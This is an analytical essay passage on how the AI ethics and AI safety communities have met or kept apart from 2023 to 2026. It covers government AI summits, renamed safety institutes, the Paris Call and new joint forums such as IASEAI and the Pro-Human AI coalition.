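A forum can become politically awkward, even without a party split, if colleagues, funders or reporters treat someone's opinion of existential risk as a sign of which side that person is on. They may then take attendance at the forum as a sign of that opinion.

Suppose a meeting on AI risk has 60 guests who consider extinction a serious danger and 40 who do not. Someone who knows only that a researcher attended would correctly infer a 60 percent chance that the researcher takes the danger seriously. If 20 skeptics stay away to avoid giving that impression, the chance rises to 75 percent for everyone who still comes, and if another ten then stay away, it rises to 86 percent. Unlike the people in Schelling's model, who leave because they dislike being outnumbered, these skeptics might enjoy the meeting but stay away because outsiders would misunderstand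 why they went.

Organizers can speed up this drift. If they expect a critic to refuse, they may instead invite someone who has appeared at such meetings before. They may also drop a speaker who would attract hostile coverage or annoy a sponsor.

The evidence that ethics researchers have avoided mixed forums so as not to seem to endorse concerns about existential risk is mostly anecdotal. No prominent ethics researcher appears to have publicly given this reason for refusing to attend, and organizers rarely publish the names of people who declined. Rejections of the pause letter are well documented, but they are weaker evidence about forums, because a speaker at a meeting can openly disagree with the other participants in a way that someone signing a letter cannot.

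There is at least one documented case of the opposite choice. In December 2023, Janet Haven, who directed the research institute Data & Society and had signed the FAccT statement, took part in a US Senate forum titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" (Haven, 2023, *Written Statement of Janet Haven*). The forum's title could easily have made her look like a believer in existential risk. Three months later, her institute released a letter asking the new US AI Safety Institute not to let speculative harms overshadow known ones (Data & Society, 2024, *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now*). In Hirschman's terms, Haven and her colleagues used voice where the politicization explanation predicts exit.

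The timing is also a problem for that explanation. Scott Aaronson remarked on the communities' mutual contempt before any of the letters appeared, so some of the hostility that might keep people apart is older than the public fight. Safety's share of AIES papers was no lower in 2025 than in 2018. If researchers began to avoid the other community's meetings after 2023, too few AIES authors did so to affect the conference's balance. Invited events may be more vulnerable, because organizers have to choose the speakers and put their names on the poster.

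## Government summits and safety institutes since 2023

The host government of an international AI summit chooses the guests, sets the agenda and drafts the closing text. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Over the same years, the British and American governments founded AI safety institutes and later removed "safety" from their names.

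### Who went to Bletchley Park

The British government did not at first describe its summit as a mixed forum. In July 2023, a member of parliament asked how it had consulted civil society about the summit. The government answered that the event would bring together key countries, technology companies and researchers, according to Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). By October, the government had added civil society to the description. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), it promised a small number of guests from countries, universities, companies and civil society who had "already done thinking in this area". The area was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

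Matt Clifford, an investor who helped plan the summit for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, wanted only about 100 people to attend. He cited the small venue and the need for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). A week before the summit, the government was still refusing to name the attendees, Byline Times (2023) reported.

The UK government published the guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), on October 31, the day before the summit opened. It names 120 organizations. In the table, the two research communities include their funders. They also include two safety groups and one funder that the government listed with industry.

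| Type of organization | Number |
|---|---|
| Governments other than the host | 27 |
| International bodies, such as the UN and the European Commission | 7 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 37 |
| AI safety groups | 9 |
| AI ethics and rights groups | 9 |
| Universities, academies, think tanks and others | 31 |

Safety groups included the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Alignment Research Center. Ethics groups included the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Others might classify a group or two differently, and the universities sent researchers of both kinds. Still, the list does not fit the idea that safety organizations kept ethics organizations out of the summit. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, had warned beforehand that civil society might be excluded,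 but during the summit he told PoliticsHome that he was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of people and issues.

Companies outnumbered the two communities combined by two to one. Half of the industry organizations were based in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The attendee list included no trade unions, and Amnesty International, Access Now and Privacy International were also absent.

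### The letter from more than 100 groups

On October 30, before anyone outside government had seen the full guest list, more than 100 organizations and individuals wrote to Sunak that the summit was a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data and AI, coordinated the letter. The signatories wrote that "the communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit" (quoted in Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They called it a closed-door event that focused too much on speculation about existential risk from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of people affected by AI were workers fired by an algorithm and loan applicants marked down because of their postcode.

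The letter's signers included many from outside the AI ethics community. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists teachers' and journalists' unions, the American labor federation AFL-CIO, an international confederation representing 191 million workers, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. AI Now and Mozilla signed the letter but still attended the summit. They objected without withdrawing, as Janet Haven did at the US Senate a month later.

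The organizers defended both the guest list and the subject. In a speech on October 26, Sunak had already argued that people should not lose sleep over extinction "right now", but that the consequences would be so serious that the summit had to address it. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate a technology it did not yet fully understand. The letter's signers therefore had two complaints against him, that the summit focused on catastrophic risk and that it would not produce binding rules for the laboratories.

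On the guest list, the UK government pointed to its consultations. It wrote in its outreach summary, published the day after the letter, that hundreds of people and organizations had taken part in 24 events, with ministers at most of them. Participants had raised bias, job losses, disinformation and autonomous weapons, and some had asked the government to state its red lines for deployment. But the government said the summary was neither its policy nor a consensus. The consultations let people outside the summit speak to ministers but gave them no control over the agenda.

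After the summit, a minister told parliament that the civil-society guests had "an important stake in the safe development of frontier AI", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). That criterion is reasonable for a meeting about frontier models, but it excludes a warehouse worker whose shifts depend on much simpler software. The letter was right about workers, who had no representatives at the summit. The Institute for the Future of Work noted in *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023) that work was not on the formal agenda.

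The letter's description of the agenda was less accurate. The first day had four roundtables on risk, covering misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. Clifford later told a UK Parliament committee that the last of these included bias and discrimination, and that the organizers saw them as "dimensions of safety". Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who reported back from that roundtable, called for tests that measure a model's effects on society in the setting where people use it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*. Ethics therefore had one of the four sessions on risk, more than the letter suggested but a smaller share than ethics groups had among those invited.

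### Dissent inside the summit

Several guests thought this was too little. On November 1, seven organizations and five individuals who were attending, including Schaake, issued the statement in which AI Now and others warned against treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts. Six of the organizations were ethics groups, but the seventh was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so the protest did not divide the guests neatly into two communities.

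CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) asks governments to study AI where people use it and not only in laboratories, to keep research that informs policy independent of industry, and to act on known harms without waiting for more research. None of these requests requires anyone to give up work on catastrophic risk. The signers also admitted that they were "a limited few" and could not speak for the people who had not been invited.

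Others objected to the language of risk. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", was in the United States at the time. According to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, she said she had become suspicious of a risk-based approach because companies were willing to support it, and that regulators should start from people's rights. Access Now had rejected risk management at the Partnership on AI on similar grounds. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who was at Bletchley, also supported a rights-based approach and complained that the main discussions left out the workers who label training data.

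People who wanted a wider conversation organized the AI Fringe, a series of London events intended to complement the summit. It brought in academics, companies and civil society. At another event the day before the summit, Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation called talk of extinction a smokescreen for the companies. These separate events gave the critics an audience, but the ministers negotiating the summit's closing text were 50 miles away.

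### What Bletchley produced

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed to keep cooperating. The text also mentions human rights, fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias. Much like the summit, the declaration covered both ethics and safety but emphasized safety.

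Safety researchers had more to celebrate outside the declaration. A writer on a forum popular with the safety community called the event a success in *On the UK Summit*, partly because all the biggest laboratories, even Meta, had published safety policies for it. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and the United States announced its own. The British government also commissioned a scientific review of the risks, which Yoshua Bengio later chaired.

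These plans covered both communities' subjects. The British institute was to study risks "from social harms like bias and disinformation" to cyberattacks and biological threats, according to the government's outreach summary. The review's first full edition, published in January 2025, had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and jobs as well as loss of control. The agenda of this one summit product then drifted toward safety. The second edition, a year later, concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable models and no longer had separate sections on bias, privacy or copyright.

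### From safety to investment

The summits' names roughly reflect how the agenda changed. The AI Safety Summit became the AI Seoul Summit, then the AI Action Summit and then the AI Impact Summit.

| Summit | Official themes | Who took part | Who signed the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | About 150 people | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Leaders online, ministers in person, major AI companies | 10 countries and the EU |
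| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | About 60 countries and international bodies, without the US and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | People, planet, progress | Governments, companies, researchers and a very large public exhibition | Nearly 90 countries and international bodies, including the US, Britain and China |

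The Seoul summit already had a broader agenda than Bletchley, but it produced the most specific safety promises of the series. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Governments agreed to link their safety institutes in an international network. None of the promises was binding, and each company would choose its own risk limit.

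For the Paris summit, the French government made safety part of "trust in AI", one of five themes. On paper, the summit moved toward ethics, and much of its closing text would have pleased the groups that had protested in 2023. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists the text's priorities as wider access to AI, less concentrated markets, sustainability, and a good effect on jobs. The signers also called for a "global reflection" on a long list of questions, starting with safety and including human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection.

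President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France at the summit, while a new foundation for AI in the public interest, one of the main gains for the ethics side, started with $400 million. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", as Computer Weekly reported. He also said that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and that his government would protect workers. His speech opposed most of the rules that the ethics and safety communities had proposed.

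The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer at first said only that Britain would join initiatives in its national interest. The government later explained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Safety advocates also disliked the text. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Unions and rights groups had used the same phrase about Bletchley 15 months earlier, so each community had now seen a summit neglect its main subject.

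The New Delhi summit continued in the same direction. India organized the work under seven headings, including skills, access to computing, science, economic development, and "safe and trusted AI". Large companies announced data centers, and AI developers made new voluntary commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Neither commitment would stop a dangerous model, but both can help ethics researchers, since a model that works badly in Hindi or Swahili serves hundreds of millions of people worse than English speakers.

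The closing declaration was voluntary and general enough for the United States, the United Kingdom and China to accept. But an American official at the summit said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

The summits drifted toward safety only until the middle of 2024. After that, the hosts wanted investment and wider use of AI, and ethics and safety became just part of a much longer program. The larger meetings probably let in more civil-society groups than Bletchley did, especially from poorer countries. But a group has less influence among thousands of visitors than among 150, so the openness that critics asked for in 2023 was much less useful to them by the time they got it.

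### The American institute and its consortium

The safety institutes had more permanent staff than the summits, and the American one also had members through the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it started in February 2024 with more than 200 organizations, later more than 280. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta joined, along with banks, universities, hospitals and defense contractors. The Center for AI Safety and the model-testing group METR joined from the safety community, and the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society joined from the ethics community. The AFL-CIO's technology institute was also a member, whereas no union had a place at Bletchley. The consortium's working groups covered generative AI, synthetic content, capability testing, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), and safety and security.

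This was one of the largest mixed forums. Both communities were small minorities in it, and members were there to contribute technical work, not to vote on policy.

President Trump returned to office in January 2025. That March, Wired reported that the institute had sent consortium members a new cooperation agreement that did not mention "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them. The earlier agreement had encouraged members to help find and correct discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth. The new one asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped work on labeling synthetic content and tracing its origin, and added America's competitive position as a goal.

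The edit removed the names of both communities from one agreement. Several hundred members could see from it what the government wanted from them. It does not show how much of the work stopped, and organizations could still study discrimination with their own money.

In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new task was to evaluate models for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign models, and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad. The White House's AI plan, published that July, treated the ethics and safety communities differently. It directed the center's parent agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk, but called for research on interpretability, control and robustness,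 which are ordinary subjects in AI safety.

### The British institute becomes a security institute

Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at a security conference in Munich. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on "bias or freedom of speech." Those risks included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

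The official exclusion of bias reversed part of the original plan, which had listed bias as the first example of a risk to study. The change may have affected the institute's daily work less than this suggests, because staff already spent much of their time on dangerous capabilities. But researchers who wanted to measure discrimination by frontier models could no longer argue that this work was within the institute's remit.

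Alignment research fared much better. In July 2025 the British institute and its partners, including the Canadian safety institute and Anthropic, opened a £15 million fund for it. The British government would have had little reason to pay for this work if it had turned entirely from safety to conventional security.

| Subject | British institute since 2025 | American center since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
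| Cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Priority | Priority |
| Alignment and control of AI systems | Research and grants | "AI safety" removed from members' agreement, but control research is in the White House plan |
| Bias and discrimination | Explicitly not a focus | Replaced in members' agreement by "ideological bias" |

The table shows that ethics work fared worse than safety work. Ethics work lost its official place in both countries, while the safety community lost a name and, in the United States, some of its standing. Most of the surviving subjects fall within the usual work of a defense or interior ministry. There is little sign that safety researchers caused this. The American officials who removed "fairness" also removed "safety" in the same edit, and Vance had explicitly mocked safety.

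Neither institute has gone back to its old name. The international network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed on in Seoul has also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name commits its members to testing without specifying what they should test for.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, Macron hosted another meeting, this time outside the summit series, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Around 50 people took part, including Sam Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

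The published lists of signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omitted one of the companies, Sakana AI. The Canadian page describes the list as open to new endorsements, which probably explains the three extra governments but not the missing company.

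Canada's list also has four civil-society signers. Three are safety organizations: Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect. The fourth is Ifri, a French institute for international relations. No rights group, union or AI ethics institute is among them. At Bletchley, the ethics and safety communities sent equal numbers of groups, but many ethics groups still felt marginal.

The text's emphasis is consistent with who signed it. It emphasizes misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of testing methods, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers are to build ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments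 promise safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale damage. The text does not mention bias, discrimination, privacy, labor or human rights.

Macron presided over two documents with opposite emphases within 21 months. The February 2025 summit text covered jobs, markets and the environment, with very little on catastrophic risk, while the Paris Call focused on catastrophic risk and had very little on the other subjects. Macron changed his emphasis as the models became more capable, so neither text shows a fixed French preference for one research community.

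The first prominent criticism came from the French safety group CeSIA, which said the Paris Call was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signers set no shared limits on risk, whereas the Seoul summit had at least asked each company to state its own. Developers are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company could decide that evaluation is neither. However, the Paris Call does cover shutdown during training and internal use, when a model might do serious damage before the public knows it exists.

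The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Without the two leading AI powers and two of the largest developers, the official text most favorable to the safety community since Seoul applies to a rather small part of the field.

Companies signed the Paris Call alongside heads of government, although nobody has settled what a company's signature on such a text means. The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026) argues that companies already take part in international AI governance without clear rules on which of them get a place, how governments use their advice, or what the companies must account for. In its survey of 32 private-sector participants, the most common answer was that stronger mandatory accountability would improve results for both themselves and the public.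 The sample is small, and companies with better habits may have been more likely to reply, but the result counts against assuming that industry always wants a text without obligations.

### Safety or national security?

Two other declarations from the same month help distinguish a drift toward safety from a turn to national security. Dozens of countries supported a statement on protecting children from AI at the Paris Peace Forum, where speakers said that companies should never expose children to untested models, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Harm to children is a present harm, and far more governments backed a statement on it than on loss of control. Governments still support action on the present harms that alarm voters of all parties, but these do not include bias in hiring or lending.

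A week after the Paris Call, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's aim as preventing the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The concern is that a rival or a criminal might obtain it. Many safety researchers also want laboratories to protect their models from theft, but a well-guarded model can still be misaligned or discriminatory.

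The Paris Call is good evidence of drift toward safety, because a government concerned only with its rivals would not need rules for shutting down its own companies' models. A turn to national security better explains the renamed institutes and the San Francisco Declaration. Ethics researchers have lost nearly all of their place in these official bodies because of that turn. Safety researchers who study weapons and cyberattacks have kept theirs, while those who study misalignment have a place only if the government in question sees it as a security problem, as Britain's does.

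## New attempts to bring both communities together, 2025 to 2026

Governments chose the guests at the summits, so some researchers and campaigners set up forums that no government runs. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) refers to both communities in its name. In 2026, a political campaign and a human-rights project also looked for demands that people from both communities could sign. The split was common knowledge by then, so these forums test whether organizers can prevent drift when they expect it.

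### An association with both words in its name

The association grew out of the Bletchley summit. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organization that later joined the association, cooperation between governments lost momentum after the summit, and a steering committee led by Stuart Russell, the Berkeley alignment researcher, started work in May 2024. The committee wanted a "global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI". The association became a nonprofit that November, and Russell is its president.

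It held its first conference in Paris on February 6 and 7, 2025, just before the AI Action Summit. Guests came from universities, civil society, industry, the media and government, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI*, an account by SRI, a research institute at the University of Toronto. Of ten well-known speakers, five are prominent in AI safety: Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind. Two, Margaret Mitchell and Kate Crawford, come from AI ethics. The other three were a journalist, an economist and the UN's technology envoy. The tracks also leaned toward safety. Safety engineering, interpretability and alignment mostly interest safety researchers, while disinformation is closer to ethics and global coordination could belong to either.

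The conference therefore started out closer to the safety community, and any later drift has to be measured from there. But the two ethics speakers were not easy recruits. Crawford had spoken at Asilomar in 2017 but was missing from the Future of Life Institute's 2019 guest list. Mitchell had co-written the angry reply to the institute's pause letter, which Russell had advised on. She had more reason than most to stay away, so her participation suggests that the fight of 2023 did not make it impossible for critics to appear beside people who fear extinction.

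Mitchell also joined the association's Council, which develops its policies. CDAC Network lists Mitchell on the Council's Community Committee with Sasha Luccioni, then a colleague at the AI company Hugging Face, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute. CDAC Network's director chairs a working group on people's right to know when an AI system is shaping decisions about them. Under Hirschman's theory, leaders who want to keep a group from leaving should give it this kind of control. It is uncertain how much control these roles give, because the Council also works on research, policy and education, and CDAC Network names only members of its own committee.

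The association now has more than 2,000 members, as well as affiliated organizations such as Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Its second conference, in 2026, brought more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. CDAC Network writes that "thousands" took part in the first conference. The two figures may well count different things, so they are poor evidence that attendance fell.

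The second program included human-rights researchers. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session on AI, human values and social norms. Its presenters included Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Zuzanna Wojciak of the human-rights group WITNESS. Whether the session counts as bridging or only coexistence depends on the audience, particularly on whether any alignment researchers came.

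The papers are harder to sort by community than the speakers. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference has 58 items, including a study of which tasks people want robots to take over, a method for protecting privacy in language models, and a paper on the official approval of safe AI systems. Privacy is a traditional ethics subject, but the method uses several cooperating AI agents, a technical approach that a safety researcher might also use. The approval of safe systems could interest a regulator from either community. Most of the experts whom Bo and colleagues surveyed, mainly through this conference, were not technical researchers, so the mix of people was probably wider than the famous names suggest.

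### Money from one side

The Future of Life Institute helps fund the association. Its *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), published five days before the first conference opened, records a recommended grant of $1.85 million. A 2026 document with the same title adds $1.95 million in July 2026. The two amounts total $3.8 million, more than half the size of the institute's 2015 grant round.

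Both grants are for general support, so the association can decide how to spend the money. The donor evidently did not mind a mixed program, because the second grant was slightly larger than the first and came after a conference where some of the institute's critics had spoken.

Even so, the association depends for part of its funding on the institute, whose conferences narrowed in 2019, when other groups had taken up present harms. If the institute specialized again, the association might have to choose between a narrower program and a smaller budget. A grant of similar size from one of the public-interest foundations would reduce this risk and help answer critics who judge a forum by its sponsor, as Mitchell judged the pause letter.

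### What a joint track would change

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a co-authorship study that found the two communities largely separate, Roytburg and Miller praised the association for trying to unite them. But they pointed out that calls for papers, including the association's own, still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. The association published the study in its proceedings in July 2026.

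With separate tracks, authors have to choose a community before anyone reads their work. For example, a paper might test whether a model's safety filter blocks harmless questions more often in some dialects than in others. That paper would concern both discrimination and how well a safeguard works, so reviewers in either track could reasonably say it belongs in the other. A joint track would clearly cover it. Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that also combines the two concerns and would require a model to resist jailbreaking and treat groups of people fairly at the same time. A filter that blocked every question in one dialect might resist jailbreaking but would fail on fairness.

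They also want joint tracks, workshops and doctoral consortia (meetings where PhD students present their research) to require technical and social scientists to write together. This rule might not bring the safety and ethics communities together, because the division between them differs from the one between technical and social research. A computer scientist who measures bias and a sociologist who studies it could satisfy the rule without involving a safety researcher. Lawyers and philosophers, who often write alone, could not take part without finding a co-author. Requiring one author from each community would fit the purpose better, but somebody would have to decide who belongs to which, and many researchers belong to neither.

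The proposal for mixed review panels is more promising. In this invented example, reviewers approve 50 percent of the papers from their own community and 30 percent of those from the other, and 80 percent of the reviewers come from ethics. The table shows the papers' average approval rates.

| How organizers assign two reviewers | Ethics paper | Safety paper |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 46% | 34% |
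| One from each community | 40% | 40% |

The mixed panel removes the larger community's advantage even though every reviewer is as partial as before. It would therefore stop a majority among reviewers from slowly enlarging the majority among authors. But safety researchers, who are a fifth of the reviewers here, would have to write half of the reviews, four times as many per person as their ethics colleagues.

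Mixed panels could also favor cautious papers. An author who has to please both reviewers may leave out a claim that one of them would dislike, much as the Partnership on AI's members left out bans. Many respondents to FAccT's survey were lukewarm about how reviewers' mixed backgrounds affected peer review, even though those reviewers shared an interest in fairness.

Roytburg and Miller suggest another way to mix the communities that needs no rule about authors. Ethics researchers who audit a model could use mechanistic interpretability to see how it reaches a biased decision. Safety researchers who want to supervise very capable systems need to know which human values to protect, and one way to find out is participatory design, in which affected people help shape a system. Such exchanges give researchers a practical reason to attend each other's talks. The first conference had at least one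 talk along these lines, by Evi Micha, on aligning AI using methods from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

### The Pro-Human declaration

Members of the political campaign have to do much less than conference participants. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) appeared in March with the aim of "keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". Its website displays the logos of 42 organizations, a much wider range than attended any of the research conferences.

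| Type of organization | Examples among the endorsers |
|---|---|
| Labor | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA |
| Religion and family | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association, Institute for Family Studies |
| AI safety | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI |
| AI ethics and policy | Center for AI and Digital Policy, Ethical Tech Project |
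| Democracy and consumers | Common Cause, Public Citizen, Protect Democracy |

Some of these groups used to be on opposite sides. In 2023 the AFL-CIO signed the letter complaining that the Bletchley summit paid too much attention to speculative existential risk. Its technology institute now endorses the same declaration as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. The list also includes both the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America.

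The declaration's central aim makes this possible, because "keeping humans in charge" can mean several things. A safety group can take it as a demand that nobody build a system too capable to control, or a teachers' union as a demand that a person, not a program, decide who gets fired. People can also endorse human control without deciding whether warnings about powerful machines shift blame away from the machines' owners, as critics of the pause letter had argued.

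The 42 do not include the best-known AI ethics institutes: AI Now, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data & Society. Access Now, Amnesty International, EFF and the ACLU are also missing. These groups may have declined or not been asked. The ethics side of the campaign consists mostly of unions, consumer groups and family organizations, while the safety side includes several of the safety community's most active campaigners. The declaration is broad, but it has connected safety campaigners with the general public more than with ethics researchers.

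### The coalition that followed

The Pro-Human AI Coalition started on September 15, 2026, with more than 50 organizations from technology, research, investment, philanthropy and other fields, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Project Liberty, which promotes people's control over their own data, is one of the groups behind it.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition presents the large companies as its opponents. Its website begins, "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." It objects to a few corporations deciding how AI works, who owns people's data and who gets the profits. It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", a phrase with something for both communities and for people who mainly dislike concentrated power. Its five programs cover policy, the design of alternative AI systems, cooperation among countries other than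 the United States and China, public messaging, and markets.

Its steering committee brings together two sources of funding that had mostly been separate. The Future of Life Institute has a seat, as does Omidyar, one of the main public-interest funders. The other three seats belong to Project Liberty, Ergo Impact and Bengio's institute, Mila. Anthony Aguirre, who helped organize the Future of Life Institute's conferences, and Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty, are co-founders of the coalition.

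At least two of the five organizations on the Pro-Human AI Coalition's steering committee give grants. They are the most likely sources of the coalition's money, though a committee seat doesn't prove that they fund it. No union or rights group has a seat. The coalition's members come from both communities, including AI Safety Asia and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and also include groups focused on whistleblowers and national security. But the people closest to the harms that ethics researchers study have less say over the coalition's direction than the grantmakers do, which was also the main complaint about Bletchley's guest list.

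The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI and Digital Policy have taken part in all three forums. The institute funds the association, endorsed the declaration and helps to steer the coalition. People from the center spoke at the association's second conference, and the center joined both campaigns. Organizations like these can introduce the two sides to each other, but if either lost interest, all three forums would be affected at once.

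### A human-rights letter from outside the usual countries

MAP-AI (Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance) approached the problem from the ethics side. A research center at National Law University Delhi runs it with the Global Network Initiative, the group of companies and rights organizations that EFF left in 2013. They started it in 2025 to help civil society take part in the New Delhi summit.

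In October 2026 MAP-AI published an open letter, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, with 80 endorsers, mostly academics, civil-society organizations and technical experts from outside the West. Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter* summarizes what they want:

- Governments should base their AI rules and their cooperation on international human rights law.
- AI companies should commit to the existing UN and OECD standards for responsible business.
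- Lawmakers should keep the process open even when the matter is urgent, with people from outside the companies closely involved.
- Countries should build several connected initiatives, not one comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator.

The MAP-AI signers welcomed the warnings about risk that AI companies' leaders and employees had given, but said these should reinforce, not displace, concern about harms that researchers had documented for years, such as biased outputs, the exploitation of data workers and surveillance. This is a milder form of the distraction argument, which ethics researchers had used in 2023 to reject the safety community's statements. The signers used it to set terms for cooperation.

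Some safety researchers would still have trouble signing. Anyone who thinks only a binding treaty can stop a race between countries would have to give up that view. The signers also worried as much about "inappropriate government action" as about companies capturing their regulators. Activists in countries where the state uses AI against its critics naturally fear such action, but a safety researcher who wants governments to be able to halt dangerous training may see strong state powers as the solution.

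MAP-AI has also taken up safety. Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* describes a February 2026 meeting with a session on leadership in AI safety and security. That autumn the project set up three working groups. One covers safety institutes, model evaluations, cybersecurity and incident reporting, according to Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications* (2026). Another may define red lines and liability rules, and the third covers infrastructure, including shared computing resources and AI in more languages.

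The groups' six leaders come from the Atlantic Council, Data Privacy Brasil, the Center for Democracy & Technology and similar organizations, none of them devoted to AI safety. Safety researchers can apply to join, but so far the project covers AI safety more than it involves the safety community. The volunteers meet online every month until June 2027 and are writing proposals for a UN dialogue in May and the Geneva summit in June.

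### Four letters with few signers in common

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares the MAP-AI letter with three letters that other groups wrote at the same time. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, and one of the four letters is partly his organization's.

| Letter | Published | Organizers | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Employees of leading AI companies, with help from two nonprofits | 1,386 |
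| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* | September 2026 | AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testers | More than 200 |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* | October 2026 | Researchers at Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations | 141 |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* | October 2026 | MAP-AI | 84 by November |

Pielemeier found that all four letters respond at least partly to the rising pace and risks of AI and treat independent oversight as essential. Three also call for shared standards. Yet relatively few people signed more than one letter, and the organizers worked independently at almost the same time. He concluded that the field badly lacks coordination.

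There is less agreement on oversight than this summary suggests. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written by company employees, mentions stronger oversight as one possible use of extra time. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Someone could support that and still want the companies to check their own models. By contrast, the two letters about evaluation deal only with access and standards for outside testers.

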